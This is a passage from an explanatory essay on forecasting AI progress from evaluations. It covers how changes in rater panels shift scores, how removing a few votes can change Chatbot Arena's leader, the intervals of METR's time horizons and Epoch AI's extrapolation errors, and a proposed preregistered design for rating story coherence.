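A new panel of raters can disturb a trend even when it ranks the systems in the same order. Yao and colleagues had five people rate questions and answers about children's stories for readability, from 1 to 5. When five new people rated the same material, the ranking did not change, but all three averages fell: from 4.95 to 4.38 for human-written material, from 4.71 to 3.85 for Yao's system, and from 4.08 to 3.14 for a weaker system.

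If a panel 0.6 points harsher took over in the last year of the five-year example, the measured slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.38. The fitted line would also end lower, so the forecast would lengthen from 4 years to 6.2. Tracking the gap between system and human texts removes most of such a shift, but not all. In the Yao repetition, that gap grew from 0.24 to 0.53 points.

### When a handful of votes changes the leader

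Preference leaderboards collect far more judgements than these studies, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues could still change the top-ranked model in a Chatbot Arena sample by reversing three votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already shown, with a similar method, that removing a small set of votes could put a different model first.

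| Data | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, one GPT-4 version lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry formula lowers a model's score more when it loses to a much weaker opponent, so these two votes were enough to keep this version behind another GPT-4 version with almost the same score.

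Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so its top models may have been further apart. Using a language model as the judge did not make rankings consistently more or less fragile.

These are worst cases, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 randomly chosen changes hardly affected the overall ranking. A trend in scores would barely change if two nearly tied models swapped places, but two votes could make a forecast of which company will lead next year wrong. Forecasters should therefore predict scores, with their intervals, rather than ranks.

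### How objective measures compare

Objective measures have wide margins of error too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

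The upper end of METR's interval is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. If the task length doubles every four months, the interval covers about 11 months of progress. In the five-year rating example, the 95% interval of a single score is 0.78 units wide, or about 19 months of progress at 0.5 units a year. The two intervals are therefore closer in width than they look, and a larger panel could make the rating interval narrower than METR's.

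The main advantage of METR's measure is that an hour means the same every year, so its scale isn't exposed to rater drift. But METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives an idea of the typical error in extrapolating objective scores. Epoch AI fitted S-curves to the scores of smaller models, then tested them on larger models left out of the fit. Its predictions of average scores on collections of tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points for models with ten times as much effective training compute.

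The error grew as Epoch AI predicted further ahead. Individual tasks were harder to predict than averages over many tasks, and steep rises were hard to predict from weak models' scores. How far a 6-point error shifts a forecast date depends on how fast the score is rising. At 20 points a year, the shift is less than four months, but at 5 points a year it is over 14 months. Forecasts of ratings are also subject to this kind of error, in addition to any drift.

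### A rating series that could support a forecast

To produce a useful series, researchers would have to fix most of its design before the first round. The following version would track the coherence of stories of about 3,000 words, which are long enough for a character to contradict an earlier scene.

| Part of the design | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | One published definition of coherence and one question, "How well do the parts of this story fit together?", with worked examples for each score from 1 to 5 |
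| Prompts | 300 unpublished prompts, of which 240 stay the same and 60 are new in each round |
| Fixed anchors | An unpublished human story for every prompt, rated again in every round |
| Old outputs | Stories stored from the first round's model, rated again in every round |
| Raters | 50 trained people, with published details of their recruitment, pay, first language and experience of writing with chatbots |
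| Reading | Each rater reads the new, old and human stories for 18 prompts, without knowing who wrote them, so three people read each story |
| Threshold | The upper end of the 95% interval for the gap between human and new stories is below 0.2 points in two successive rounds |

With the variances used earlier, the estimated gap between human and machine stories would have a standard error of about 0.05. This would rise to 0.07 if raters differed in how much they favour human stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A standard error of 0.07 is just small enough to detect the bending in the example. With only five raters who differed by the same amount, the standard error would be about 0.14, no matter how many stories they read.

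The human stories and the old outputs correct different errors. If raters become harsher about everything, scores for human stories fall too, and the gap between human and model stories hardly changes. If raters learn to recognise machine writing and mark it down, as practised judges might, the old model's stories will fall further behind the human ones. A drift of 0.1 points a year would be hard to see after one round, because the standard error of the change is about 0.08. After four years it would total 0.4 points and be obvious. The organisers could then subtract it, or withdraw the forecast if the drift exceeded the limit they had set.

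The organisers can use the new prompts to check for leakage. If a model does much better on the 240 old prompts than on the 60 new ones, they should use only the new ones for that model and report the larger error that results.

The organisers should state the threshold in a preregistration, a dated public document that they can't change after seeing the results. They should also use it to name the curves they will fit, such as a straight line and an S-curve, and to commit to publishing every resulting date. Otherwise they could choose a threshold or a curve that produces the date they expect.

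At 15 minutes per story and $12 an hour, each round of ratings would cost $8,100 in wages. Commissioning 300 unpublished human stories would cost far more, although the organisers would need to replace only a fifth of them each round.

The organisers also wouldn't have to wait five years for a first forecast. Developers have released the weights of many older models, so the first panel could rate new stories by models from several years in one sitting. Rater drift between years can't affect these ratings, because the same people would judge every model under the same instructions. The best open-weight models often perform worse than the best proprietary ones, so the organisers would have to forecast the two groups separately until they had enough rounds of ratings for both.
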